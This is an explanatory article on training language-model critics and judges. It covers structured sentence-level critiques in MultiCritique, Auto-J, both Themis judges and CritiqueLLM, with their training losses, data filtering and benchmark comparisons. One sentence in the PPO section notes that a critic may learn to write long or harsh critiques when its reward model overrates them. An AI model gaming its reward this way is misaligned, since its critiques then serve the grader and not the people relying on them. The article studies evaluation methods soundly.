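# Training language models to critique other models' responses with sentence-level critiques, criteria and judgement scores

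## What is a trained critic, and what does it write?

A critic is a language model trained to write critiques, which describe what is wrong with another model's response to a query. Many critics end the critique with an overall score for the response. A judge is any language model used to score or compare responses, whether or not it was trained to do so. A critic is therefore a judge only if it gives a score.

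Critiques range from a sentence or paragraph of free comment to a structured list with a separate entry for each flaw and the same fields in every entry. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed example of the structured kind, MultiCritique, a method for building a set of critiques and training critics on it.

### What critics are for

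Most critics are used for evaluation. Developers compare models by the quality of their answers to many queries, and paying people to grade those answers is slow and expensive, so they use a judge instead. This requires only a score. The critic's text is needed for revision, where a model that receives its own answer with a list of flaws and suggested fixes can write a second draft. Scores are also used in training, where developers sample several responses to one query, have a judge score them, and train the model on the best ones or on the contrast between good and bad ones. *CRITICEVAL* (2024), a benchmark of how well models critique, cites ChatGLM-Math, whose developers trained a critic to score mathematical answers and used the scores in both ways.

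Critics can also help human evaluators. Much of model training relies on human ratings, and a rater who misses an error rewards it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a model on human-written critiques of short summaries. They then asked paid labellers to find every flaw they could in new summaries. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model. The assisted labellers found about 50 per cent more flaws.

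A harder version of the test used summaries that other labellers had written to contain a flaw that was difficult to detect. Labellers found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with assistance and 27 per cent without it. To check whether people were simply accepting the model's critiques, the writers of the misleading summaries judged the critiques' validity. They rated 71 per cent of those from assisted labellers as valid and 73 per cent of those from unassisted labellers, which suggests that the assisted labellers were not just accepting bad critiques. However, the critic had learned from critiques by the same pool of labellers, so the experiment partly measures how well a group can be reminded of its own standards.

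The same experiments gave weaker evidence that critiques improve revisions. Revisions made with a critique appeared to beat revisions made without one only when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept the one that the model itself rated most helpful. Sampling several revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work even better. Small models gained almost nothing from either method.

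### Critics, reward models and prompted judges

A reward model also grades responses, but it returns only a number. Lan and colleagues used one to sort responses into three levels of quality before anyone critiqued them, and its average scores for the three levels were −1.41, 0.70 and 1.69. A reader can rank the responses from these scores, but can't tell whether a response at 0.70 is acceptable or what is wrong with it. Lan and colleagues left reward models out of their comparison of critics because the scores reflect only relative differences in quality and there is no text to assess.

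Saunders and colleagues asked the same model to estimate the probability that an answer had a flaw and to write a critique naming the flaw. They found no clear sign that critique writing was catching up with flaw detection as models grew, and concluded that large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. Someone who only needs to rank responses may therefore lose information by relying on the written critique.

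A trained critic differs from a general model prompted to judge in how it was trained. With the right instructions, GPT-4 can list the flaws in a response using the same fields as a trained critic, and MultiCritique's training critiques come from general models prompted in this way. A trained critic is usually much smaller, and so cheaper to run. Lan and colleagues' critics have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

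In early work, training noticeably improved critiques. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that Alpaca, a small general model, tended to give positive feedback whether a response was right or wrong. Saunders and colleagues' trained critic wrote helpful critiques more often than a prompted general model did, but still much less often than people. Both comparisons used models that are now several generations old.

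### One structured critique, from query to score

Lan and colleagues print a complete query and response, with extracts from the critique. The query casts the model as a Viking conquering enemy lands and stops mid-sentence at "Your name is". The response has five sentences in the first person. A preparatory step added a tag after each one, from [S1] to [S5], so that the critique can refer to it. The speaker gives his name as Bjorn Ironside [S1], then names his father, Ragnar Lothbrok, and claims strength and courage in battle [S2]. He then describes his skill as a tactician and his many victories [S3], his ambition to expand his clan's territory [S4] and his readiness to face any enemy [S5].

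The main part of the critique is a list of analytical critique units, or ACUs. An ACU is the entry for a single flaw, and it has five fields. The first one in the example reads, in paraphrase:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | [S2] |
| Description | The account of Bjorn's background lacks historical and cultural depth |
| Criterion | Information Richness |
| Severity | Moderate |
| Suggested revision | Add detail on Ragnar's influence, perhaps through a battle or prophecy that shaped Bjorn's ambitions |

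Another unit covers [S2] and [S3] together. In it, the critic writes that Bjorn shows no respect for his adversaries and no diplomatic skill, and suggests adding both. It lists the criterion as Style and the severity as moderate. Units can span several sentences because some flaws, especially omissions, can't be traced to a single sentence.

A summary under eight headings follows the list. The response does well on harmlessness and text quality. For completeness, accuracy, richness, knowledge, style and understanding of the user's intention, the summary gives partial credit and mentions something missing. The critique ends with a score of 6.2 out of 10.

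A reader may disagree with parts of this critique. The user asked for a conquering Viking, so a lack of diplomacy is a matter of taste, and Style is an odd heading for it. The remark under Accuracy is about missing depth, not a false statement, so it repeats the complaint about richness. But the format makes such disagreements easy to state, because a reader can reject one unit, or one label within a unit, and keep the rest.

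### What the fields mean and what they add

The criteria are the named standards the critic judges a response against. Some developers write one set for each type of task. In MultiCritique, GPT-4 writes a new set for each query, with broad criteria and up to three narrower ones under each, marked as normal, medium or important. For a query about finding a dead body in a hotel room, one broad criterion is completeness, and a narrower one under it is that the response should advise leaving the scene undisturbed and contacting the hotel or the emergency services. Each ACU names one criterion, so a sentence with two kinds of flaw gets two units. The instructions are to use a narrow criterion wherever one fits. Both Viking units use a broad one.

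The critic labels each flaw by severity, which in MultiCritique is negligible, minor, moderate or severe. It also gives the whole response a judgement score from 1 to 10, with decimals allowed. Written definitions explain what the scores mean. A reference response, which GPT-4 wrote to satisfy all the criteria, scores around 8. Scores from 7 up to 9 mean that the response is about as good as the reference. Scores from 5 up to 7, which include the Viking example's, mean that the response is of moderate quality and somewhat addresses the query.

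The critic gives its score last so that it can take its critique into account. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same order for people who grade translations. Annotators first mark every error as minor or major, and can then take those errors into account when they score the whole passage from 0 to 100.

By contrast, Shepherd, the critic that Wang and colleagues trained at Meta, writes free-form paragraphs. Part of its training data came from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where the team treated replies to an answer as critiques of it. They used keywords and community votes to filter out jokes and mistaken objections, and also collected replies after which the author had edited the answer. For the rest, expert annotators compared a model's answer with a correct one and commented on each type of error. The team then joined the comments on each answer into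 one paragraph with words like "Firstly" and "Besides". This produced 1,317 examples, at a quoted price of $8 each. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, Shepherd won 53 to 87 per cent of comparisons on average, depending on the rival. Human evaluators rated it roughly level with ChatGPT.

In one of the annotators' examples, about a recipe for homemade clay, the feedback explains that the answer lists "baking power" instead of baking soda. A person can easily use that comment, but it is much harder for a program to work out which sentence is wrong, how much the error matters, or, in a longer paragraph, where one complaint ends and the next begins.

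An ACU records a flaw's location, criterion, severity, description and suggested fix in separate fields. The location saves a reader from searching, and it lets software group several critics' comments on the same sentence and merge duplicates. The criterion lets a developer count flaws by kind or set aside kinds that don't matter for a given product. The severity keeps a clumsy phrase from counting as much as a wrong dose in medical advice. The suggestion gives a reviser something to act on, and a trainer can test it by making the revision and checking whether the response improves. A free-form paragraph fully provides only the description.

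The larger benefit for training is probably that a checker can review a structured critique piece by piece. In MultiCritique, GPT-4 reviews every unit before it enters the training set, and most of the faults it looks for are each confined to a single field: a wrong criterion, a wrong severity, an inaccurate description or a bad suggestion. If a unit identifies a real flaw but overstates its severity, the checker only has to correct the severity label, whereas the same mistake in an unstructured paragraph would require rewriting the paragraph or discarding it.

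### Where the format came from

The practice of recording errors by location, type and severity comes from translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a framework from two EU projects that began in 2012, has annotators record errors this way. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues applied it to machine translation on a large scale and argued that any overall score already rests on an implicit list of errors. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had labellers give each critique one of four severities. The labellers often wrote a revision too, and in some rounds they added a category and highlighted the words at fault, but the model learned to write only a single critique in plain text. Shepherd's annotators also sorted errors by type in 2023, but the team lost the types when it merged the comments. MultiCritique trains the critic to write all five fields itself.

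### How developers train a critic

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is learning by imitation. Developers collect queries, responses and good critiques of those responses. They then adjust the model so that, given a query and a response, it assigns a higher probability to each successive word of the example critique. With N examples, training lowers the quantity

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(Cᵢ | qᵢ, rᵢ),

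where p(Cᵢ | qᵢ, rᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to critique Cᵢ of response rᵢ to query qᵢ. In MultiCritique the text to imitate also includes a description of the task, the criteria and a reference response, so the critic learns to write out its own standards before it applies them.

SFT treats every example as correct, so if an example contains a false complaint, the model learns to make complaints like it. The formula also doesn't include whether one critique is better than another. Preference pairs add that information. For a critic, a preference pair consists of two critiques of the same response, with one marked as better.

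One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model on them. This reward model grades critiques, whereas the one described earlier grades responses, but the machinery is the same. It gives each critique a number, and the difference between the two numbers becomes a probability that the first critique is the better one:

P = σ(r₊ − r₋).

Here r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected critique, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give P ≈ 0.82. In the basic version, training lowers −log P, which raises the preferred critique's score relative to the rejected one's.

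The reward model then guides reinforcement learning, in which the critic learns from grades on its own attempts rather than from examples. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The critic writes a new critique and the reward model scores it. PPO makes critiques that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how much each update can change the model. Lan and colleagues train their critics with SFT and then PPO. The method's weak point is the reward model, which only approximates a careful reader's judgement. If it overrates long or harsh critiques, the critic will learn to write them.

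Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting critic and train the live one so that, compared with the copy, it favours the preferred critique over the rejected one. The quantity to lower is

−log σ( β [ log(p(C₊)/p₀(C₊)) − log(p(C₋)/p₀(C₋)) ] ),

where C₊ and C₋ are the preferred and rejected critiques, p is the live critic's probability, p₀ is the frozen copy's, and β controls how closely the live critic stays to the copy. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run than PPO. In its standard form, however, the critic learns only from the critiques already in the pairs, and these may not contain the mistakes that it makes itself by that stage of training.

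## How were Auto-J, Themis and other judges trained?

Before MultiCritique, developers of small judges drew on two sources of supervision, written judgements from a stronger model (usually GPT-4) and human ratings. Training a small model to imitate the stronger model's judgements is called distillation. GPT-4 can generate an explanation for its judgement of any response, but the explanation may be wrong. Human ratings, which researchers had collected for years while testing summarisers, translation systems and chatbots, are generally a better guide to quality. However, most of them are numbers with no text from which a model could learn to write a critique.

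Auto-J was trained mainly on GPT-4's output. Themis was also trained to write judgements using GPT-4's output, but its developers used human ratings to help decide which of GPT-4's judgements to trust.

### Auto-J's scenarios and criteria

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, set out to train one judge for the whole range of requests people send to chatbots. They sorted these requests into 58 scenarios in eight groups: summarisation, exam questions, code, creative writing, functional writing, rewriting, general communication and standard language-processing tasks. A scenario can be as narrow as writing song lyrics or checking a fact, and a catch-all covers the rest.

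The team then wrote criteria for each scenario by hand, 332 in all. The planning scenario has twelve. Four concern content (clarity, feasibility, creativity and thoroughness) and two concern format (structure and layout). The other six are basic criteria that many scenarios share: following instructions completely, accuracy, information richness, harmlessness, text quality and working out what the user wants. Some of the eight headings at the end of MultiCritique's Viking critique have similar names. Some criteria have exemptions, such as accuracy, which doesn't apply when the user asks for an opinion.

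The team trained a separate model to classify queries by scenario so that they could attach the right criteria to each one. The classifier picked the right scenario for about 73 per cent of its test queries. That is respectable given how many scenarios there are and that some overlap, but GPT-4 must sometimes have received criteria for the wrong type of request.

### How GPT-4 wrote Auto-J's training judgements

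In pairwise mode, Auto-J compares two responses and picks the better one or labels them a tie. In single-response mode, it writes a critique of one response and scores it from 1 to 10.

For the pairwise examples, the team started from public datasets of human comparisons between two responses to the same query. GPT-4 received the query, both responses and the criteria for the scenario. It was told to discuss only the criteria that separated the two responses, add any other factors that mattered, and then give a verdict. The team discarded judgements that contradicted the human verdict. They kept at most 100 examples per scenario, for a total of 3,436. Many scenarios reached 100, but simplifying code had only one example and summarising notes had two.

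The human labels therefore filtered only GPT-4's verdicts, so a judgement that picked the right response for a bad reason, such as an imaginary flaw in the other response, would have passed.

The single-response examples had no such check. The team took 960 responses from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' queries and votes. At first they gave GPT-4 the scenario's criteria, as in pairwise mode, but its critiques followed the list too closely. They then called GPT-4 three times for each response: once to write a critique with the criteria, once to write one without them, and once to merge the two and add a score.

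In one Auto-J example, a user asks for a five-day trip plan for France, and the response covers only four days. Without the criteria, GPT-4 pointed out the missing day and the long journey from Paris to the Riviera on day 4. With the criteria, it noticed the missing day but not the long journey, and added that the plan had no detailed timings, packed in too many attractions, lacked originality and gave no budget. The merged critique keeps nearly all of these points and scores the response 5. It is more complete than either draft, but the user never asked for a budget or for unusual attractions. Auto-J learned to imitate text that includes those two complaints, whereas in MultiCritique's format a checker could delete them or mark them as negligible.

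The scores are also skewed low. For the two drafts, GPT-4 was told to write only about shortcomings, and just 34 of the 960 responses received a final score of 7 or more. Auto-J's own scores are similarly bunched together. When Li and colleagues used it to rate 53 models on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, the models' average scores ranged only from 4.3 to 5.7. Such scores can still be used to rank models, but a 5 from Auto-J doesn't mean that a response is halfway between terrible and perfect.

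### Training Auto-J

The team trained Auto-J by SFT alone, starting from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's open model Llama 2. Judges often favour a response because of its position. To reduce this bias, the team added a copy of every pairwise example with the two responses swapped and the judgement rewritten to match. They also duplicated the single-response examples to keep the two types in balance.

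Auto-J's input leaves out the criteria that GPT-4 used to write the judgements, because models that received them during training performed poorly and often just paraphrased them. Auto-J had to learn the standards from the judgements themselves. As a result, nobody has to classify a query before using Auto-J, but users can't easily change the standards, for example by asking for a score for coherence alone. MultiCritique's critic also has to supply its own criteria, but it writes them out, so a reader can see which ones it applied.

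In pairwise mode, Auto-J lists distinguishing factors with an explanation of each, then gives a verdict. In single-response mode, it writes ordinary paragraphs and a score, with no separate fields for the location or severity of a flaw.

### Auto-J's own results

Li and colleagues first tested Auto-J on 1,392 pairs of responses, 24 from each scenario, with a human verdict for each pair. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if both verdicts matched the human one. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would score about 11 per cent. Auto-J scored 55.0 per cent, compared with 62.3 for GPT-4, 46.1 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 42.7 for ChatGPT. Auto-J gave the same verdict in both orders 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85.9 for GPT-4.

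Its results were weakest on tasks where a judge has to know the right answer. It scored 38.9 per cent on exam questions, slightly below ChatGPT, and 47.5 per cent on code, compared with GPT-4's 68.3 per cent.

In a separate test, four graduate students compared critiques of 232 responses without scoring the responses themselves. They preferred Auto-J's critique 107 times and GPT-4's 84 times, with 41 ties. Auto-J may have beaten its teacher because GPT-4 wrote these critiques in one call from a short instruction, whereas Auto-J had learned from the merged output of three calls. Auto-J's lead comes entirely from two groups of scenarios, functional writing and general communication, where it won 62 to 17. It lost 45 to 67 across the other six groups, including 2 to 8 on exam questions.

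Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the critiques, and its preferences were more one-sided than the students'. GPT-4 preferred Auto-J's critiques to ChatGPT's 171 times and called 5 ties, while the students preferred Auto-J's 117 times and called 72 ties. The team suggests that Auto-J's clear layout may have led GPT-4 to pay less attention to the content. This matters for other judges too, because developers often use GPT-4 to evaluate their critiques.

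One of the critiques that the Auto-J team presents as a success shows why a critique's content needs careful reading. A user asks how to grill salmon. The response recommends medium-high heat, with 5 to 7 minutes on the first side, until the fish flakes easily with a fork, and 3 to 4 minutes on the other. Auto-J's critique says the response lacks specific cooking times, then quotes those times. It also says the response gives no detailed way to tell when the fish is done, although the response mentions flaking, the usual sign. It adds that the response should cite sources and ask about the user's grill, and gives it a score of 5.

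Auto-J's scores agreed with GPT-4's. When Auto-J chose the best of 32 responses from a small Llama 2 model, GPT-4 gave the chosen responses an average score of 8.34, compared with 8.14 for those ChatGPT chose. Auto-J's ranking of the 53 models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard had a correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4's. But Auto-J's training data came from GPT-4, so these results mainly show that Auto-J learned to score like GPT-4 and are weaker evidence that it scores like people.

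Li and colleagues also trained a version of Auto-J to give pairwise verdicts without explanations. It agreed with people 55.0 per cent of the time, so writing explanations did not make the verdicts better or worse. A standard reward model trained on the same pairs agreed with people 54.5 per cent of the time. The reason to have Auto-J write critiques is therefore that they can help someone understand a verdict or revise a response.

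### Other judges that learned from GPT-4

Auto-J applies one set of standards learned in training. Prometheus, which Kim and colleagues released in 2023, instead receives its standards with each item, as a scoring rubric and a reference answer. This makes it easy to judge something unusual, but someone has to supply the rubric and the answer. UltraCM is a critic trained on the written critiques in UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's scores and comments on other models' responses.

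Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) argued in *CRITIQUELLM* that judges of this kind often write critiques too general to separate a good response from a slightly better one, especially without a reference answer. On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark with human scores, GPT-4's scores for individual responses had a correlation of 0.63 with the human scores when it received a reference and 0.52 when it didn't.

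To solve this, they first had GPT-4 critique individual responses from ten models with a reference answer available. The reference was GPT-4's own answer to the query, which a person had checked and corrected where necessary. GPT-4 then rewrote the critiques in two ways to create training examples for other settings. In one, it combined the critiques of two responses into a comparison. In the other, it removed any direct mention of the reference but kept the detail that the reference had helped it find.

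The two rewrites can be done in either order, and both orders produce a comparison without a reference. The team kept an example only if both orders gave the same verdict, and discarded 7.7 per cent. They took the low figure as a sign of acceptable quality. It shows that the rewriting was stable, but both orders start from the same critiques by the same model, so an error in the original would probably appear in both results.

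Ke and colleagues report that CritiqueLLM outperformed ChatGPT and every open judge they tested, and that it matched GPT-4 in system-level correlation, which compares the average scores of whole models. A high system-level correlation is easier to achieve because errors on single responses largely cancel out in an average. With references, ChatGPT reached 0.96 at the system level but only 0.44 for individual responses. A critic has to judge individual responses correctly, so the lower figure is more relevant.

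Dependence on GPT-4 was common enough that *Self-Judge* (2024) presented its method as the first attempt to train a judge without GPT-4's scores.

### Themis's collection of human ratings

For *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) at Peking University started by gathering 58 existing datasets in which people had rated the output of language systems. The datasets cover nine tasks: summarisation, dialogue, translation, story writing, paraphrasing, simplifying text, correcting grammar, turning data into sentences, and writing under set constraints.

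In most of these datasets, people rated one aspect of the text at a time, such as the coherence of a summary or how surprising the end of a story is. Many datasets named an aspect without defining it, so the team wrote the missing definitions. Unlike Auto-J, Themis was therefore trained to apply a standard that comes with the request. Given a text, its source and a definition, Themis writes a short analysis and a rating from 1 to 5, without needing a reference answer.

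Hu and colleagues say the collection has about 0.5 million samples, but their counts for the nine tasks add up to nearly 650,000. More than half of these are translations, almost all from Chinese to English, so training on a random selection would have produced mainly a judge of translations. To prevent this, the team treated each combination of task, aspect and rating as a category and sampled 100 items from each. In categories with few items, they used several analyses of the same text, and they reworded the definitions for variety.

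The human ratings had no explanations, so the team asked GPT-4 to evaluate every sample ten times, using a setting that made its answers vary. GPT-4 wrote an analysis before each rating.

### The three filters

The team then had far more evaluations than they needed, and used three checks to choose among them.

The first was self-consistency, which is the share of the ten ratings that agree with the most common one. In symbols, if r₁ to rₙ are the ratings and r̂ is the most common value, then

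self-consistency = (number of ratings equal to r̂) / n.

Suppose GPT-4 rates the coherence of a summary ten times, giving it a 4 seven times, a 3 twice and a 5 once. The consistent rating r̂ is 4, and self-consistency is 7/10 = 0.7. The team prioritized samples with high self-consistency and, for SFT, kept only the evaluations that gave the consistent rating. In this case, the seven evaluations that gave a 4 remain as candidates.

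A model can be consistently wrong, so the next check compared GPT-4's rating, r̂, with the human rating. Because the datasets used different scales, the team converted r̂ to the human scale. For example, if the human scale ran from 0 to 100, a 4 out of 5 from GPT-4 would become 75. A human rating of 70 would then count in the sample's favour, and a rating of 20 would count against it.

Finally, GPT-4 checked whether each remaining analysis kept to the aspect in question, since a comment on grammar doesn't belong in an evaluation of coherence. It also checked whether the tone of the analysis matched the rating, so an analysis that praised a text and then gave it a 2 would fail. MultiCritique's later review by GPT-4 has a similar purpose but examines each flaw separately, whereas Themis's developers could only accept or reject an analysis as a whole.

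These checks left 67,180 examples for SFT. The human ratings influenced which examples Themis learned from, but GPT-4 produced all the text and ratings that Themis learned to imitate. If human raters noticed a serious flaw that GPT-4 missed, the two ratings would be far apart and the checks would probably remove the example. Themis's training therefore favours cases that GPT-4 already judged correctly.

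### Rating-guided DPO

After SFT, the team trained Themis further on preference pairs, which required no new annotation. In each pair, the chosen evaluation had the sample's consistent rating and the rejected one had a different rating. In the example above, any of the seven evaluations with a 4 could be chosen, and any of the three with a 3 or a 5 could be rejected. The team used 10,000 pairs and prioritized those with a large difference in rating, because they expected these preferences to be more reliable. A pair from this example would have had low priority, because its ratings differ by only 1.

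The training method is DPO with one extra term. In the notation used earlier, the quantity to lower for each pair is

−log σ( β [ log(p(C₊)/p₀(C₊)) − log(p(C₋)/p₀(C₋)) ] − α |R(C₊) − R(C₋)| ).

C₊ is the chosen evaluation, C₋ is the rejected one, and R is the rating in each. The first part, which is the same as in ordinary DPO, measures how far the judge has moved towards the chosen evaluation and away from the rejected one since preference training began. The new part, α|R(C₊) − R(C₋)|, is a margin that the first part has to exceed. The team set α to 1, so the margin equals the difference between the two ratings.

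Suppose the first part is 2 for some pair. In ordinary DPO the loss is then −log σ(2), or about 0.13, and the pair has little further effect on training. If the ratings are 4 and 3, the margin is 1 and the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.31. If they are 4 and 1, the margin is 3 and the loss is −log σ(−1), or about 1.31, so the pair still has a large effect. The judge must therefore separate a 4 from a 1 by much more than a 4 from a 3.

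Hu and colleagues explain the margin as a way to treat pairs more equally. When two ratings are far apart, one would expect a strong preference, so a modest one shouldn't count as success. The margin subtracts the part of the preference expected from the ratings.

In each pair, an evaluation is chosen or rejected because of its rating, not directly because of the quality of its analysis. An evaluation with a rating of 3 might describe the worst flaw in a text better than one with a 4 and still be rejected. This suits a judge used mainly to produce scores, but a developer who wants better critiques needs some way to compare the critiques themselves.

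### How much each step helped

Hu and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when a judge puts texts in the same order as people do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. They averaged it over six datasets held out of training. The full Themis model, which has 8 billion parameters and started from Llama 3, scored 0.542. Ordinary DPO, without the margin, scored 0.528, and SFT alone scored 0.508. Preference training therefore added about 0.03, and the margin accounted for a bit less than half of that.

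Filtering had a similar or larger effect. A model trained on 67,000 unfiltered samples scored 0.476, and training on the whole unfiltered collection raised this only to 0.493. A model trained on the filtered data scored 0.508 without any preference training, although the whole collection was several times larger than the filtered set.

Yu, Sun and colleagues later trained a judge in the same two stages, SFT and then DPO (*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*). Huang, He and colleagues replaced the second stage with reinforcement learning on the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict (*Think-J*).

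### Themis against Auto-J

On SummEval, a dataset of summaries, Themis's scores had a rank correlation of 0.553 with human scores, compared with 0.198 for Auto-J's. The results on all six datasets were as follows.

| Dataset | Texts and aspects | Auto-J | GPT-4 | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Summaries, four aspects | 0.198 | 0.511 | 0.553 |
| Topical-Chat | Replies in a dialogue, four aspects | 0.425 | 0.746 | 0.725 |
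| SFHOT and SFRES | Sentences written from data, two aspects | 0.141 | 0.320 | 0.333 |
| QAGS | Summaries, factual consistency | 0.226 | 0.637 | 0.684 |
| MANS | Stories, overall quality | 0.380 | 0.473 | 0.551 |
| WMT23 | Translations from Chinese to English | 0.104 | 0.437 | 0.405 |
| Average | | 0.246 | 0.521 | 0.542 |

The gap on SummEval overstates how much better Themis is as a judge. People rated each summary separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Themis received the definition of each aspect and gave four ratings. Auto-J can't rate a single aspect, so Hu and colleagues compared its one overall score with each of the four human ratings. An overall score could match all four only if those ratings always rose and fell together.

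MANS is a fairer test, because people rated only the overall quality of the stories. The gap is smaller there but still large, with Auto-J scoring 0.380 and Themis 0.551. Themis's newer starting model explains at most part of the gap, because the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is the same size and generation as Auto-J's starting model, still averaged 0.500 when trained with Themis's method. Much of the remaining gap is more likely due to Themis's familiarity with the tasks. It had trained on other datasets for the same tasks, while Auto-J had trained mostly on chatbot conversations.

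The team also tested both judges on two tasks new to Themis, long-form question answering and instruction following. Themis averaged 0.545, GPT-4 0.442 and Auto-J 0.317. On one task, Auto-J beat Themis on four of the five aspects (clarity, completeness, politeness and relevance). On the other, it did badly on every aspect, scoring 0.033 for simple language and 0.095 for example usage, where Themis scored 0.684 and 0.835. A general sense of quality tracks an aspect like completeness quite well but helps little with a narrow one.

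A judge given the definition of an aspect may still not keep to it. To test this, Hu and colleagues damaged good texts in one respect, such as fluency, and checked whether the ratings for other aspects fell. Those ratings should hardly have changed, but they fell on average by 0.79 points for Themis, 0.98 for GPT-4 and 1.27 for Prometheus. Some of the fall may be legitimate, because it is hard to damage one aspect without affecting another. Still, drops this large mean that the ratings of separate aspects overlap, even in a judge whose developers had filtered its training data to keep them apart.

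### The other judge called Themis

*Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a second judge called Themis, which is unrelated to the Peking model. It learned from GPT-4, and its training was more like Auto-J's. Alibaba Cloud offers it as a paid service. A third *Themis* is a family of reward models for code.

The Alibaba team used 10 scenarios and 81 criteria, which they drafted and revised with the help of a language model. Fewer scenarios are easier to tell apart, and the team's classifier chose the right one for 93 per cent of test queries. Unlike Auto-J, this judge receives the criteria for the scenario each time. It selects those that matter for the query and can add its own. It then gives an overall rating from 1 to 5, followed by a list of strengths and shortcomings, each with its own score. The list is a step towards separate entries for each flaw,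 but the judge writes it after the overall rating and so can't use it to decide that rating.

Auto-J had hardly any examples for some scenarios because real queries are spread unevenly across them. The Alibaba team therefore generated queries for each scenario. For seven scenarios, a model wrote questions about a given passage. For mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, suitable passages were hard to find or the questions were poor, so a model acted as an examiner with a set subject, audience and difficulty. Five other models answered the queries, and GPT-4 judged the answers. This produced 10,000 judgements of single responses and 5,000 comparisons, with 500 comparisons per scenario.

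Hu and colleagues at Alibaba report that their judge came close to GPT-4 on queries like those in its training and did slightly worse on others. They also found that a reference answer helped with closed questions, which have a definite answer, but made little difference or did harm with open-ended ones. This limits what can be concluded from CritiqueLLM, whose developers gave GPT-4 a reference for every type of query.

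They found that training on more of GPT-4's judgements didn't reliably make the judge better. They blame flaws in the judgements, and propose filtering the examples by how difficult the instructions are to follow. The Peking team's experiments also suggest that filtering helps, since training on their filtered examples worked better than training on a far larger unfiltered set.

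## How is a training set of sentence-by-sentence critiques built?

Lan and colleagues built their critiques from individually checked flaws, whereas the training data for Auto-J and Themis was filtered one whole judgement at a time. Four models separately critique the same response, then GPT-4 reviews every flaw they report and combines the ones it judges valid into one critique. This produced 32,100 critiques for supervised fine-tuning, with no examples labelled by hand.

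### The queries

The queries come from six public datasets. The team took every query from Auto-J's data and from DEITA, a set of instructions selected for quality. They added 3,200 English conversation openings that people had rated highly from OpenAssistant, and 2,000 questions from MetaMathQA (maths) and CodeFeedback (programming). They also sampled 1,000 queries from each of 28 categories in OpenHermes-2.5, a large general collection. None of the training samples come from the test sets of the two benchmarks the team later used to evaluate their critics.

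The OpenHermes queries alone would come to 28,000, but the finished dataset has only 10,700 queries. Lan and colleagues have released the dataset but don't explain how they narrowed down the queries, so nobody could rebuild it exactly from their description.

The queries cover 123 tasks, made up of Auto-J's 58 scenarios and 65 categories from OpenHermes. The dataset is less varied than this sounds, because some tasks overlap, such as "plan" and "planning", and there are four kinds of summarisation. By the team's counts, about a third of the samples also belong to just three tasks: maths, code generation and a catch-all called "default".

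Those counts add up to 64,258, almost exactly twice the size of the dataset, so the team probably counted every sample twice. If so, 32 of the tasks have only one query each, including writing a love letter and writing a press release. GPT-4 writes new criteria for every query, so even these tasks get criteria that fit them, but a critic can't learn much about press releases from one example.

### Responses of different quality

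A critic trained only on poor responses may learn to criticize every response. Auto-J's single-response examples were skewed toward poor responses, with few high scores. To get a more even mix, Lan and colleagues had eleven models answer the queries, ranging from 2 billion parameters (Gemma-2B) to 72 billion (Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat). The reward model InternLM2-20B-reward scored the answers, and the team used the scores to pick a low-, a medium- and a high-quality response to each query, which produced 32,100 query-response pairs.

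The team argues that these responses are more realistic than the ones used to train Prometheus. For Prometheus, GPT-4 wrote answers at five levels of quality but based them all on a reference answer, so they closely resemble it. Answers from eleven models are more likely to contain the kinds of mistakes a critic will have to assess in practice.

The reward model only had to sort the responses roughly, and its scores aren't part of what the critic learns to write. When the project began, the reward model led RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. The team says it agreed well with human judgements in early tests but gives no figures.

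The team didn't trust its usual method of sorting responses by quality for maths and code questions. Instead, it used GPT-4o's answers as the high-quality responses and answers from eight open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, as the low-quality ones, with no middle level. This assumes that GPT-4o is usually right and the smaller models are usually wrong, but on easy problems the smaller models will often be right too. The harm is limited, because the quality level only affects which responses enter the dataset, and the critiquing models judge each response independently of that level. Still, the dataset may contain fewer real errors in maths and code than the team intended.

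### The task description, criteria and reference response

Before any model critiques a response, GPT-4 writes a task description, a set of criteria and a reference response for the query. Lan and colleagues call these the "crucial information".

The task description is a short statement of what the user wants. The team added it because in early tests models often misread the purpose of a query. The unfinished Viking query, for example, could be a request to complete the sentence or to play the character, and the description specifies which before the critiques start. When a query is the last message in a longer conversation, GPT-4 also takes the earlier messages into account.

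GPT-4 can write at most 15 narrow criteria for a query, each with a description. For the query about finding a dead body in a hotel room, seven of them are:

| Broad criterion | Narrow criterion | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Leave the scene undisturbed and contact the hotel or emergency services | Important |
| Completeness | Report the death promptly to the authorities | Important |
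| Completeness | Keep yourself and others safe | Medium |
| Accuracy | Describe the legal obligations correctly | Important |
| Accuracy | Give correct advice on whom to contact first | Important |
| Information richness | Give step-by-step guidance, including whom to call | Important |
| Information richness | Explain how to avoid contaminating the scene | Medium |

These criteria fit the query far better than a general list would. GPT-4 had instructions to avoid redundant criteria, but four of the seven are partly about contacting someone. If a response doesn't mention the police, a model could report that omission under all four, and a later step would have to merge the duplicates.

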